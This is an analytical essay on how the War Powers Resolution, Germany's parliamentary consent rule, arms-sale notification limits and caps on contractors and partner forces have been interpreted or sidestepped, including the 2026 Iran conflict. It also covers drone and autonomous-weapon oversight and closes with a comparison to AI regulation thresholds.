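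FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, cites earlier operations that presidents reported even though they exposed American forces to little risk, including the 1998 strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan, the 2016 strikes on Houthi sites in Yemen, and the 2017 and 2018 strikes on the Syrian government. A president could answer that reporting an operation out of caution does not concede that it involved hostilities. But Congress has also used that word broadly in later resolutions. In 2019 it counted refuelling other countries' aircraft over Yemen as hostilities, and in 2020 it counted the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani.

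FCNL also notes that the administration described the boat campaign as part of an armed conflict while denying that it involved hostilities. An armed conflict gives a government wider legal authority to kill, and the 60-day limit does not apply if there are no hostilities. The two claims are hard to reconcile because the House committee chose "hostilities" as the broader term.

The Senate rejected a resolution against the strikes by 48 votes to 51 in October 2025, and the House rejected another by 210 to 216 in December. The strikes were still going on in May 2026, without authorisation from Congress. The administration has therefore been able to act on its legal position, although neither Congress nor a court has endorsed it.

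### The ceasefire with Iran

The administration argued that the hostilities with Iran were over. It could not argue that the bombing had carried no risk to Americans, because by early May the war had killed 13 American service members and injured hundreds.

The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 7 April, and Trump later extended it. On 30 April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate hearing that "the 60-day clock pauses or stops" in a ceasefire, according to OPB's *Republicans say they will defer to Trump on Iran war* (2026). On 1 May, the day of the deadline, Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated".

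By 7 April, the 60-day clock had run for 36 days. If the ceasefire only paused the clock, Trump had 24 days left, but if it ended the hostilities, any later fighting would start a new 60-day clock. Trump's letter supports the second interpretation.

The administration's argument is partly persuasive. The Resolution requires a president to end hostilities and does not prohibit starting again after a real peace. If a ceasefire could never end the 60-day count, a president who had fought for 60 days might need a vote before responding to a new attack by the same country years later. The Resolution also has no test for when fighting has ended, and the 1975 definition of hostilities, which administrations of both parties have used, depends on exchanges of fire.

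Critics answer first that the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports. Trump did not mention the blockade in his letter. "A ceasefire means bombs aren't dropping," Kaine said in Axios' *Pentagon calls timeout on War Powers* (2026), adding that a blockade was still hostility. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called the blockade a defensive measure. But the Supreme Court treated President Lincoln's blockade of the southern states as conclusive evidence of a state of war in the *Prize Cases* (1863), and the Office of Legal Counsel has called a blockade "a belligerent act".

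The critics also dispute that the shooting had stopped. On 19 April an American destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, the Toushka, and marines seized it. On 4 May, three days after the letter, American forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six Iranian military speedboats. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, said on 5 May that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire began. The administration might say that the Toushka incident was not an "exchange" of fire, since the Americans did the shooting, but it can't say that about the fighting on 4 May.

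Officials also contradicted the letter. Trump said "We're in a war" on the day he sent it. In late April the State Department's legal adviser had described the conflict with Iran as "ongoing" since at least June 2025, according to POGO's *The War Clock Never Stopped*. If both the adviser and the letter were right, the months of relative calm between the fighting of June 2025 and February 2026 did not end the conflict, but a few weeks of ceasefire in April did.

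The critics have the better argument on the facts. Under the House committee's definition, the blockade alone kept the clock running, and even under the executive's own definition, hostilities had resumed by 4 May. The question would have been closer if there had been a complete ceasefire, with no blockade and no shooting.

### Starting the clock again

On 17 June Trump and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding declaring a permanent end to military operations. Trump later accused Iran of breaking it by attacking merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and ordered new strikes. In a letter dated 10 July, he notified Congress that hostilities had resumed on 7 July. The administration considered this the start of a new 60-day window, according to *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

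POGO replies that the hostilities had never ended. Both sides kept launching strikes in May and the first half of June, and the memorandum stopped them for only about nine days. Before the first deadline, CBS News quoted Katherine Yon Ebright of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, predicting that the administration might use the ceasefire to reset the clock. She said that neither the Resolution's text nor its design allowed this.

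Earlier presidents had also divided long conflicts into short ones, a practice Finucane calls "salami-slicing". In 1987 and 1988 President Reagan's administration fought Iran in the Persian Gulf for at least ten months, but it reported each clash separately and sometimes told Congress that it considered the matter closed. In August and September 2014 President Obama filed nearly weekly reports on strikes against the Islamic State. His administration then argued that Congress had already authorised the strikes in 2001. President Biden did much the same as his predecessors when he reported strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria between October 2023 and January 2024.

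In each case, the president could say that American forces were responding to a particular attack and stopped once they had done so. That may be an honest description of a single night's fighting, and Bridgeman and Finucane regard Obama's first few reports as a good-faith effort to describe separate operations. But it is harder to treat attacks as separate when they form a pattern, and the Reagan administration described them differently to different audiences. It reported separate incidents to Congress, but when Iran later sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, American lawyers defended the American strikes as a response to a "recurring pattern" of Iranian violence.

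The war clock has no aggregation rule like those for cash and mergers. Even by Trump's dates, only 91 days passed between the ceasefire and the new strikes. A rule that counted all fighting with the same enemy within 180 days, the period American merger law uses for asset purchases, would have treated the two rounds as one. The president could still have responded to a new attack, but would have needed Congress's consent to keep fighting after the remaining days on the clock ran out.

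### Where the Iran dispute stands

The second window, counted from the date of the letter, closed around 8 September, but the operation continued. Vice President JD Vance said that month that he "wouldn't call it a war right now" because major combat had lasted only about six weeks. Trump said he called it a military conflict, not a war, because "you are supposed to get approval", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls it a war, then a ‘military conflict.’* (2026). The newspaper reports that officials now rely on the reduced intensity of the strikes. This reasoning is closer to Koh's argument than to the claim in May that the fighting had ended.

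The House voted for a third time to end the Iran war on 15 September, by 220 to 204, with seven Republicans in favour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026). The Senate rejected a resolution nine days later by 49 to 50, and rejected another by 48 to 51 on 19 November, after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who had said in April that "the statute does need to be followed", argued that the current operation did not meet the legal definition of hostilities, according to Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026). Thom Tillis, another Republican, had supported the September resolution but voted against the November one, calling it "just a statement from Congress" because it would not go to the president.

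By late November, Congress had neither authorised the war nor ended it by law. Opponents of the war were now trying to restrict its funding, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand was leading an effort to bar spending on offensive operations in a funding package due by 11 December. The Pentagon had put the cost of the war at $48.3 billion as of 13 November. Senator Peter Welch warned that the president could move funds within the Pentagon, so a ban might not be enough. The advocacy group NIAC Action had also sued in September, as Scripps News reported in *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*, and the case was still pending.

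The Resolution may still restrain presidents politically, as Ebright suggests. In January 2026 some Republican senators dropped their support for a measure on Venezuela only after the administration assured them it would not use ground troops. But on Iran, the Resolution should have ended the fighting without Congress's approval. Instead, the president interpreted the limit for himself, and Congress needed a two-thirds majority to overrule him.

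### Prior consent in Germany

Germany's government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends armed forces into an operation abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court derived this requirement from the constitution in 1994, and the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 set out the procedure.

The government needs the Bundestag's consent if German soldiers are, or are expected to be, involved in armed operations. Humanitarian missions are exempt when soldiers carry weapons only for self-defence and are not expected to be drawn into fighting. The government's request must state the mission's purpose, area, legal basis, duration, cost and maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and it can withdraw its consent later. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must then seek approval without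 delay.

The maximum number of soldiers works as a second threshold. If the Bundestag approves 500 and the government wants to send 700, it needs a new mandate. An American president who reports an operation to Congress faces no comparable limit on its size.

Small missions can follow a simplified procedure. The government explains why the mission is of low intensity and importance, and the request goes to every member. The request counts as approved after seven days unless a parliamentary group or 5 per cent of the members demand a full vote. The Act gives examples such as a scouting party or a few soldiers serving with an allied force, and it excludes participation in a war.

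A government could try to divide a larger mission into several small ones so that each qualifies for the simplified procedure. The Act has no explicit rule for adding them together, but 32 of the Bundestag's 630 members could force a vote on any of them. The procedure is therefore much less useful for avoiding oversight than a threshold below which parliament is told nothing.

The main test of the German rule involved surveillance flights on which German soldiers never fired a shot. Between February and April 2003, as the United States prepared and launched its invasion of Iraq, German crew members flew over Turkey in NATO's AWACS aircraft. The government described the flights as routine protection of an ally and did not seek the Bundestag's approval. The Free Democrats, then in opposition, took the case to the Constitutional Court.

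The court ruled for them in May 2008. It held that parliament must consent when there are concrete signs that an operation may lead to the use of armed force and the soldiers are close to being involved. A theoretical possibility is not enough. Turkey bordered Iraq, which was about to be at war, and the aircraft were part of a system that would have directed Turkey's air defences if Iraq had attacked. The court decided for itself whether fighting was to be expected, without deferring to the government, and held that doubtful cases should be decided in parliament's favour.

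Under the American definition of 1975, the flights would probably not have counted as hostilities, because there was no exchange of fire. They might have counted as "imminent" hostilities, but only if the crews faced a serious risk from hostile fire.

Under the German rule, a vote can delay an allied operation, and NATO partners who share aircraft with German crews have to consider whether parliament will let those crews fly. The court had refused to intervene during the mission and ruled five years after it, so the ruling settled the rule for future cases but came too late for the Bundestag to vote on that mission.

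### Arms sales and their dollar limits

A dollar threshold seems to leave less room for argument than one that depends on "hostilities". Section 36 of the US Arms Export Control Act requires the executive to notify Congress before approving a large arms sale. The table gives the thresholds for government-to-government sales that were in force in April 2025, when Trump ordered officials to propose that Congress update them.

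| What the United States is selling | Most countries | NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Major defence equipment, such as aircraft or missiles | $14 million | $25 million |
| Any defence articles or services | $50 million | $100 million |
| Design and construction services | $200 million | $300 million |
| Usual waiting period after notice | 30 days | 15 days |

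Similar limits apply when an American company sells weapons directly under an export licence, though the limit for certain firearms is only $1 million. The $14 million and $50 million limits date from 1981. Like the $10,000 cash limit, they have not kept up with consumer prices, which have more than tripled since then.

Notification gives Congress time to object, but the sale does not need its consent. To block a sale, Congress has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress has never blocked a sale this way. The president can also waive the waiting period by declaring an emergency. Trump's administration did this in May 2019 for about $8.1 billion of weapons, mostly for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose forces were fighting in Yemen. Congress passed resolutions against the sales, Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override him.

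Section 36 applies its dollar limits to each letter of offer (the document in which the government proposes a sale) or licence application separately, rather than to everything a country buys over a year. A country that orders $40 million of ammunition in March and another $40 million in June could therefore stay below the $50 million limit both times.

In August 2020, the State Department's inspector general reported that the emergency declaration for the sales had complied with the Act, but that the department had not fully assessed the risk of civilian casualties. The inspector general also found that since January 2017 the department had approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates that were below the notification limits, so Congress received no advance notice of them. Together these transfers were worth an estimated $11.2 billion, more than the whole emergency package.

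The average transfer was worth about $2.7 million, less than a fifth of the lowest limit in the table. Armed forces constantly buy spare parts, repairs and training, so two countries with large stocks of American weapons would be expected to place thousands of small orders. But some of the transfers included parts for precision-guided bombs, which members of Congress particularly wanted to review. The inspector general did not find that officials had split larger sales to avoid notification.

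Arms sales to Israel raised a similar suspicion. The Washington Post reported in March 2024 that US officials had told members of Congress in a classified briefing of more than 100 separate sales approved and delivered to Israel since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The government had made only two sales public, one of tank ammunition for about $106 million and one of artillery shell components for $147.5 million, both under emergency powers. The others reportedly included thousands of guided bombs and other munitions. Some former officials and arms-control specialists thought so many sales in five months looked like a way to avoid scrutiny. The State Department replied that it had followed Congress's procedures and regularly briefed members even when the law did not require a notice.

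The number of sales alone can't settle this. Israel was at war and needed many kinds of supplies quickly, and some deliveries may have come from larger sales that Congress had reviewed years earlier. In theory, 100 sales of general military goods, each just under $100 million, could have totalled nearly $10 billion without notice to Congress. Nobody has published the individual values that would show whether this happened.

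Splitting is therefore suspected in the Israeli case but has not been shown in either case. Showing it would take evidence such as consecutive orders for the same weapon just below a limit, or messages in which officials discussed how to divide a purchase. Section 36 has no equivalent of the structuring offence in banking law, so even proof that officials split orders to stay below a limit might not show that they broke the law.

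Section 36 also gives Congress some information about smaller sales, through quarterly reports that list offers of major defence equipment worth $1 million or more and the total value of sales to each country. Congressional staff could use these to look for clusters of sales just below a limit, as researchers have done with mergers. But the reports arrive up to 60 days after the quarter ends, by which time the government may already have delivered the weapons.

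## Military work handed to contractors, partner forces and machines

A limit on military force has to specify whose fighting counts, as well as how many days or troops it allows. The War Powers Resolution, which gives a president 60 days to fight without Congress's consent, applies to "United States Armed Forces". If contractors, a foreign army or machines do the fighting, a president can argue that the 60 days never began. Congress has since written rules for some of these substitutes, often after an operation that its earlier rules didn't cover.

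### Whom the War Powers Resolution counts

The War Powers Resolution does not define "armed forces". Jensen (2014) notes in *Future War and the War Powers Resolution* that another federal statute defines them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Coast Guard. A CIA officer or a private security guard belongs to none of these, even when armed and in combat.

Section 8(c) extends the Resolution to some fighting by foreign troops. Assigning American service members to "command, coordinate, participate in the movement of, or accompany" foreign troops counts as introducing American forces if those troops are fighting or face an imminent threat of it. The foreign troops can be "regular or irregular", so the section covers militias and rebels as well as national armies. If ten American officers go into battle with a foreign battalion, the president must report it even if the Americans never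 fire.

Under this limited attribution rule, a foreign force's battle counts as an American matter only when American service members take part in one of the listed ways. Sending that force money and weapons would not be enough.

Congress was thinking of Vietnam, where the American war began with advisers. A House committee report, which Jensen quotes, cited President Kennedy's increase in military advisers from 700 to 16,000 as an example of a change that presidents should have to report. Senator Thomas Eagleton, a Missouri Democrat, had already proposed counting advisers who went on combat missions with foreign troops, according to a law review article reprinted in the Congressional Record's *War Powers Act* (1973).

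On 20 July 1973 Eagleton also corrected a flaw in the Senate's war powers bill. The bill required specific consent from Congress before advisers could join foreign forces in combat. But the clause that stopped presidents from treating old treaties as consent mentioned only the "introduction" of American forces, so a president could have claimed that a treaty allowed him to send advisers. The Senate accepted Eagleton's amendment, which made assigning advisers a form of introduction (Congressional Record, 1973). Section 8(c) uses the same wording.

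Eagleton's main amendment to the war powers bill failed that day. It would have treated anyone who worked for a US government agency, or under contract to one, as a member of the armed forces if that person fought abroad or advised foreign forces that were fighting. Leaving such people out of the bill was a practical concern, because the CIA had spent years running a secret war in Laos with local fighters and civilian pilots. Senator Jacob Javits, the bill's main sponsor, disagreed with the amendment, though he said in the Congressional Record that it did not go to the heart of the bill. After rejecting it, the Senate passed the bill by 72 votes to 18, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 303*. In November Eagleton spoke in support of President Nixon's veto because he thought the final version gave presidents too much freedom to start wars, as Teaching American History's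 *Debate to Override President Richard Nixon's Veto of the War Powers Resolution* records.

Suppose an American joins a foreign militia's attack on a town. If the American is an army captain assigned to the militia, the War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours, and its 60-day limit applies. If the American is a CIA officer, the attack instead falls under the rules for covert action, which since 1974 have required the president to approve each operation and inform Congress but set no time limit. If the American works for a contractor, the Resolution does not apply, and what Congress learns depends largely on which agency is paying.

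Wide notice could expose a secret operation and the people in it, which is a reason to treat spies separately. But the need for secrecy does not justify exempting a covert war from a deadline, because Congress could have kept the reports secret and still required its consent for the war to continue past 60 days.

Even when service members are involved, section 8(c) depends on facts the government controls. President Reagan sent a few dozen military trainers to El Salvador in 1981, during its civil war, and filed no report. His administration said the trainers would stay out of combat. Members of Congress sued, but a federal court dismissed the case in 1982 because it did not think it could determine how close the trainers were to the fighting.

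### Counting contractors in Colombia

Congress limited contractors as well as troops when it approved $1.3 billion in 2000 for Plan Colombia, which helped Colombia's government fight drug traffickers and the guerrillas who profited from the trade. It allowed at most 500 American troops and 300 American civilians working for contractors in the country on any one day, and eight federal agencies had to plan their spending around these limits, according to the Miami Herald's *Personnel Cap in U.S. Aid to Colombia a Concern* (2000).

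The caps on US troops and civilian contractors in Colombia were meant to avoid a rapid escalation of American involvement in a civil war, according to *Congress Votes to Double US Troops in Colombia* (2004), an article in the advocacy newsletter Drug War Chronicle. A cap on troops alone would have let the government give a soldier's job to a civilian and send the soldier elsewhere. Capping both groups limited this substitution.

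Congress changed the limits to 400 troops and 400 contractors in 2001. In October 2004, at the administration's request, it raised them to 800 troops and 600 contractors, increasing the combined total from 800 to 1,400. The increase was part of the annual defence authorisation act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Andean Counterdrug Initiative (ACI) and Related Funding Programs*.

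The cap worked better than the War Powers Resolution in one respect. When the executive wanted more people in Colombia, it had to ask Congress to change the law, and Congress voted on a specific number. Nobody could avoid that vote by arguing about what "hostilities" meant, because the cap applied whether or not anyone was fighting.

However, the contractor limit counted only US citizens. US government contractors also hired pilots, mechanics and other staff from Colombia and elsewhere in Latin America, and could add more of them without getting closer to the limit. If a company replaced 50 American mechanics with 50 Peruvians, the official count fell by 50 while the amount of work stayed the same.

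Hiring foreigners was often sensible for other reasons, because they spoke Spanish and usually cost less, and the United States wanted Colombians to take over the work eventually. If Congress set the cap mainly because it feared that American deaths or kidnappings would draw the country into the war, it was reasonable to count only Americans. That fear had some basis. In February 2003 guerrillas captured three American contractors whose surveillance plane had crashed, and held them for more than five years. But if Congress wanted to limit how much of Colombia's war the United States was paying for, it should have counted every worker on an American contract or capped the spending itself.

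The daily limit also did not cap how many Americans could serve over a year. With 1,400 places and staff replaced every three months, 5,600 Americans could have served in a year without breaking it. That matters little for the size of the operation on any given day, but it could matter to a legislator who wanted to know how many citizens the government was putting at risk.

### Paying for the contras in Nicaragua

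The Reagan administration used the CIA to support the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Congress tried to limit funding for this support through a series of increasingly strict measures, known as the Boland Amendments after Representative Edward Boland.

The first Boland Amendment, in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money for the purpose of overthrowing Nicaragua's government. Officials could say they had a different purpose, such as stopping Nicaragua from sending weapons to rebels in El Salvador, even if the contras wanted to take power. A year later Congress capped spending on the contras at $24 million, which made its purpose less important. In October 1984 Congress prohibited any spending that would have the effect of supporting the contras' military operations, "directly or indirectly". The prohibition covered the CIA, the Pentagon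 and any other agency or entity "involved in intelligence activities".

The same 1984 statute declared that American forces should not enter Central America for combat, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. That passage was a "sense of Congress", which has no legal force, and Reagan had said he did not intend to send them. The contras were already doing the fighting, so it was the binding restriction on money that affected the war.

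Members of the National Security Council staff, who advise the president, kept the contras supplied. The best known was Oliver North, a Marine officer. Saudi Arabia gave $32 million, Taiwan gave $2 million, and private American donors also contributed. The staff also arranged secret weapons sales to Iran, and about $3.8 million of the profits went to the contras, which gave the Iran-Contra affair its name.

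People disagreed about whether the 1984 amendment bound the National Security Council staff. A lawyer for the president's Intelligence Oversight Board advised in 1985 that it did not, because the council was not an intelligence agency. The majority on the congressional committees that investigated the affair concluded in 1987 that it did. The president's executive order on intelligence gave the council the highest role in directing covert operations, and the staff had taken over work the CIA could no longer do. The majority had the better argument, because the words "involved in intelligence activities" describe what a body does, whatever its official status.

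The amendment restricted "funds available to" the agencies, so it was also unclear whether it covered Saudi Arabia's gift, which never entered the US Treasury. But the officials who requested and directed the gifts were on government salaries and used government offices and communications. The committees' minority replied that Congress had no constitutional power to forbid a president from asking other governments for help. That argument is stronger for a conversation between heads of state than for managing a supply operation day to day.

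Congress had also made its intentions less clear in late 1985, when it allowed the State Department to ask other countries for humanitarian aid for the contras. One could infer from this either that other officials were not allowed to raise money or that asking foreign governments had been acceptable all along. An explicit rule for every federal employee would have avoided both arguments.

The Boland Amendments contained no criminal penalty. Prosecutors relied mainly on related offences, such as lying to Congress and destroying documents, which were easier to prove than a breach of an ambiguous spending rule.

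### The 1991 rule on covert action

Congress responded to Iran-Contra by defining covert action as secret activity by "the United States Government". This definition applies to the whole government, so a president cannot avoid the covert action rules by giving the work to a different office. Before a covert action begins, the president must normally sign a written finding that it is necessary for foreign policy and important to national security.

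The finding must also disclose whether the government expects a third party outside its control to pay for the action or take a significant part in it. Under this rule, a president who planned to use Saudi money for the contras would have had to disclose the planned outside funding. The intelligence committees normally receive the finding, though in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit access to eight senior members of Congress.

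The duty is only to report, and the statute requires the president to state whether a third party will be involved, but not to identify it. A legislator told that "a foreign government" would pay for an operation would still have to ask which government, and what it expected in return.

An earlier version would also have counted an American request that a foreign government or private citizen carry out a covert action as a covert action itself. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign that version in 1990, partly because he feared it would interfere with ordinary diplomacy. His objection had some merit, because diplomats constantly discuss what other governments might do, and a rule that covered every hint would be impossible to follow. But the final version is easier to avoid, because a president can encourage an ally to act alone and later claim that the United States had no part in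 the operation.

The 1991 statute also excludes "traditional military activities" from its definition of covert action. The exception exempts ordinary secret planning by the armed forces from the intelligence rules, but it also means a secret military programme may not need a finding.

### Partner forces and section 127e

The 2004 defence act that raised the Colombia caps also created a programme for paying foreign fighters. Congress made it permanent in 2016 as section 127e of title 10 of the US Code, with a spending limit of $100 million a year. The Pentagon can use the money to support foreign armies, irregular forces, groups or individuals who help American special operations forces fight terrorism. The annual limit is small by the Pentagon's standards, but it would be enough to pay 10,000 fighters $10,000 each.

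The defence secretary must normally notify Congress 15 days before support for a new force begins, and must provide regular reports. The notice describes the force, the support and the American operation it will assist. It goes to the "congressional defense committees", which the U.S. Code defines as the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. That definition does not include the foreign affairs committees, which handle war powers. Those committees may therefore not learn that a programme could lead to combat, even when other members know a great deal about what it costs.

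Ebright argued in her 2022 Brennan Center report *Secret War* that American troops had used such programmes to direct and accompany partner forces, and sometimes ended up in combat that the government did not report under the War Powers Resolution. Section 8(c) seems to cover much of this work. If American soldiers plan a raid with a partner force and travel with it towards a defended target, it is hard to deny that they "coordinate" or "accompany" it.

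The executive responds that section 127e provides money and does not authorise anyone to use force. On this view, American soldiers are there to advise and usually stay back when the partner force attacks. If they have to fight, they rely on the president's power to defend American troops or on the 2001 law that authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. The government has also tended to treat brief clashes as too isolated to count as hostilities.

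Parts of this answer are reasonable. A soldier who trains recruits at a secure base is not at war, and members of Congress who vote for the programme each year know that it supports armed groups. But the 2001 law addresses only half of the criticism, because an authorisation passed by Congress lifts the 60-day limit and not the duty to report. That duty applies "in the absence of a declaration of war", and Congress has not declared war since 1942, so a president who relies on the 2001 law should still report new hostilities within 48 hours.

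A section 127e notice comes before the operation and describes what the Pentagon plans to support, so it cannot replace a war powers report, which describes what has happened to American forces and the legal authority for it. If a training programme turns into a series of battles over two years, the original notice may still describe the spending accurately but give Congress little information about the fighting.

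The same question arises when the partner is a large, rich army. From 2015 the United States refuelled aircraft for a Saudi-led coalition that was bombing Yemen, shared intelligence with it, and advised and equipped it. Bridgeman, Pomper and colleagues (2019) write in *The War Powers Resolution* that this almost certainly made the United States a party to the conflict under international law. The Obama administration explained the support to Congress. But because American forces were not exchanging fire with the enemy, it never reported the support under the Resolution, and the 60-day period never began.

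Refuelling is the hardest part of that support to exclude under the text of section 8(c). An American tanker crew that refuels a foreign bomber in flight could well be said to "participate in the movement" of a foreign force. Sending intelligence from an office in the United States fits that phrase less easily, even if it contributes more to the bombing.

Congress got further by attaching a condition to the support. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, used the Resolution's fast procedures to introduce a requirement that the administration certify the coalition's efforts to reduce civilian casualties before refuelling could continue. He then had it included in a must-pass defence bill. Bridgeman and colleagues call the requirement instrumental in ending the refuelling. It applied whether or not American forces were in hostilities. The resolution that President Trump vetoed in 2019 would have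 required him to remove American forces from hostilities, which his lawyers said did not exist.

Congress also separately requires reports and briefings on military force and support for partner forces, under a provision in the same chapter of the U.S. Code as the War Powers Resolution. These reports can help members learn what American troops are doing, but they do not start the 60-day clock.

### Remote weapons and the risk to soldiers

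A partner force still needs soldiers, whereas a remote weapon can reduce the number of people in danger to almost none. Jensen argues that the War Powers Resolution will therefore become less and less effective. In one example, an allied government asks for help against an insurgency and the president sends 100 armed drones. Pilots fly them from Nevada, and the drones are launched and maintained at an airport in a neighbouring country, so no American enters the country where the fighting takes place. Jensen thinks the executive would not regard this as introducing armed forces, despite the destruction the drones could cause.

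Jensen argues that "armed forces" means people. In the debates of 1973, members of Congress spoke of "troops" and of Americans' "sons", and section 8(c) refers to "members" of the armed forces. Jensen also argues that the executive's interpretation of "hostilities" depends heavily on the danger to those people. President Obama's lawyers cited low risk as one reason for continuing to bomb Libya in 2011, and an official in the Trump administration later treated it as decisive for strikes on boats.

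The first part is weaker than the second. Legislators in 1973 talked about soldiers because soldiers did the fighting, which does not show that they meant to exempt uncrewed weapons. The federal definition that Jensen cites lists organisations such as the Air Force, and an Air Force drone belongs to the Air Force wherever its pilot is. Jensen also acknowledges evidence against reading "armed forces" to mean only people. The Resolution exempts deployments that relate solely to "supply, replacement, repair, or training" of the armed forces, and repair normally refers to equipment. Congress has also distinguished the armed forces from their "members" elsewhere, so it could have written "members" here if it had meant only people.

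Presidents have since reported some remote attacks, including the first boat strike, which suggests they do not always think the absence of ground troops exempts them from reporting. The definition of hostilities remains the larger obstacle.

The problem is greater with computer attacks. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, destroyed almost 1,000 centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. Jensen points out that an air raid with the same result would surely have raised the question of war powers, but neither the president nor Congress appears to have thought that Stuxnet did. Congress later authorised offensive computer operations "subject to" the War Powers Resolution. Jensen observes that this wording only requires the executive to follow the Resolution when it applies, and doesn't specify when it applies.

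Jensen would amend the Resolution to cover armed forces "personnel, supplies or capabilities", and to apply to violations of another country's sovereignty as well as to hostilities. The 100 drones and Stuxnet would then both require a report. But "violations of sovereignty" could include a single surveillance flight or a minor intrusion into a foreign computer network, and if Congress received hundreds of such reports, it might miss the important one. A narrower amendment could cover attacks that kill people or cause serious physical damage, whoever or whatever carries them out.

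Matthew Waxman, who contributed to Bridgeman and colleagues' collection, doubts that a single statute can effectively regulate drone strikes, computer operations and work with partner forces. He would rather Congress used hearings and its control of spending. The Yemen refuelling partly supports his view, but those tools work only if members of Congress know about an operation. Remote operations are easier to keep quiet than those from which soldiers return wounded.

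### When a machine decides to fire

In each of these examples a person still decides to attack. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has examined the possibility that a government could let a machine start hostilities. The main reason would be speed. A system that defends a computer network or a ship may have only seconds to respond to an attack, too little time for an officer to consult a superior, let alone for a president to consult Congress.

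Leaders already let military commanders use force in self-defence without asking first. But a commander can notice that an apparent attack makes no sense, or hold fire because the wider political situation calls for caution. A machine may apply its instructions correctly to a case that nobody foresaw. If two countries use such machines near each other, a mistaken response by one could trigger the other before anyone understands what happened.

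The War Powers Resolution requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. For an autonomous weapon, the consultation would have to happen before deployment, because there would be no time for it once the weapon had detected a threat. The Resolution also covers imminent hostilities, so if a president sent an armed, self-directing ship into contested waters with permission to fire, the duty to report to Congress could begin the day the ship arrived. But the executive would probably deny that it had this duty if the ship had no crew.

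The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as updated in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Many of these weapons must pass a review by senior officials before formal development and another before the armed forces can use them. The reviewers consider, among other things, whether the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions and whether its use would comply with the law of war.

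Some systems are exempt, including those that defend a base or ship against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Both exceptions make practical sense, but urgent needs are most common just before or during a conflict, when a new weapon is most likely to affect whether fighting starts or spreads. The directive is also an internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

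Congress has started to ask for information about these approvals. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it changes the directive. The act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

These reporting triggers apply to weapons, whereas the War Powers Resolution applies to operations. Congress might learn from a report that the Pentagon has approved an armed underwater drone, but that approval would not settle whether the president could lawfully send 50 of them into another country's waters. Legislators could require a war powers report whenever the military deploys an autonomous weapon with permission to attack without further human approval. The deployment order would then trigger the report, and officials could not avoid it by pointing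 out that no soldier was in danger.

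## How military and commercial triggers differ, and what each offers AI law

A company planning a merger and a president planning an air campaign both judge for themselves whether they have reached a legal threshold, but the consequences of judging wrongly are very different. The table compares five of the older rules with the AI laws now in force in California and the EU. "Silence" means that the legislature or authority does nothing.

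| Rule | Who decides that the threshold is passed? | What does silence mean? | Do delegates count? | Who can sue? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US War Powers Resolution | In practice, the president | Forces must withdraw after 60 days, though presidents have often stayed | Foreign troops, if US service members command or accompany them; not contractors or the CIA | Legislators and soldiers have tried, and courts have usually dismissed their cases | None |
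| German deployment law | The government, then the Constitutional Court | No deployment, except that small missions may start after seven days | German soldiers in allied units; the Act does not mention contractors | Parliamentary groups | None; the court can declare a breach |
| US arms-sale notification | The executive, sale by sale | The sale may proceed after 15 or 30 days | Exporters need licences under similar limits; separate orders do not add up | The Act gives nobody a right to sue over a missing notice | None for a missing notice |
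| US merger notification | The companies, subject to checks by two agencies | The deal may usually close after 30 days | Yes, every company under the same parent | The government | More than $50,000 a day |
| US cash reporting | The bank, from what it knows | The transaction proceeds at once | Yes, anyone acting for the customer | The government | Fines; up to five years in prison for structuring, or ten in serious cases |
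| California SB 53 | The developer | The developer may proceed | Affiliates' revenue counts; contractors' computing is unclear | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | The provider; the Commission can also designate | The provider may proceed but has duties | A client that markets a commissioned model under its own name is the provider | The Commission can fine; providers can appeal to the EU courts | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

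The War Powers Resolution is stricter on paper than American merger law, because a military operation has to end if Congress does nothing, while a merger can go ahead if the agencies do nothing. In practice, merger law restrains companies more than the Resolution restrains presidents, because an agency can take a company to court and win.

### Why courts decline war-powers suits

American courts once decided such cases. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held that a navy captain had unlawfully seized a ship sailing from a French port. Congress had authorised the seizure only of ships sailing to French ports, so the captain had to pay damages even though he had followed the president's orders. Since 1945, courts have dismissed nearly every challenge to a president's use of force, according to *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026).

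In *Campbell v. Clinton*, 26 members of Congress sued over the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. The courts held that they lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because Congress as a whole could have passed a law forbidding the campaign. But a president can veto such a law.

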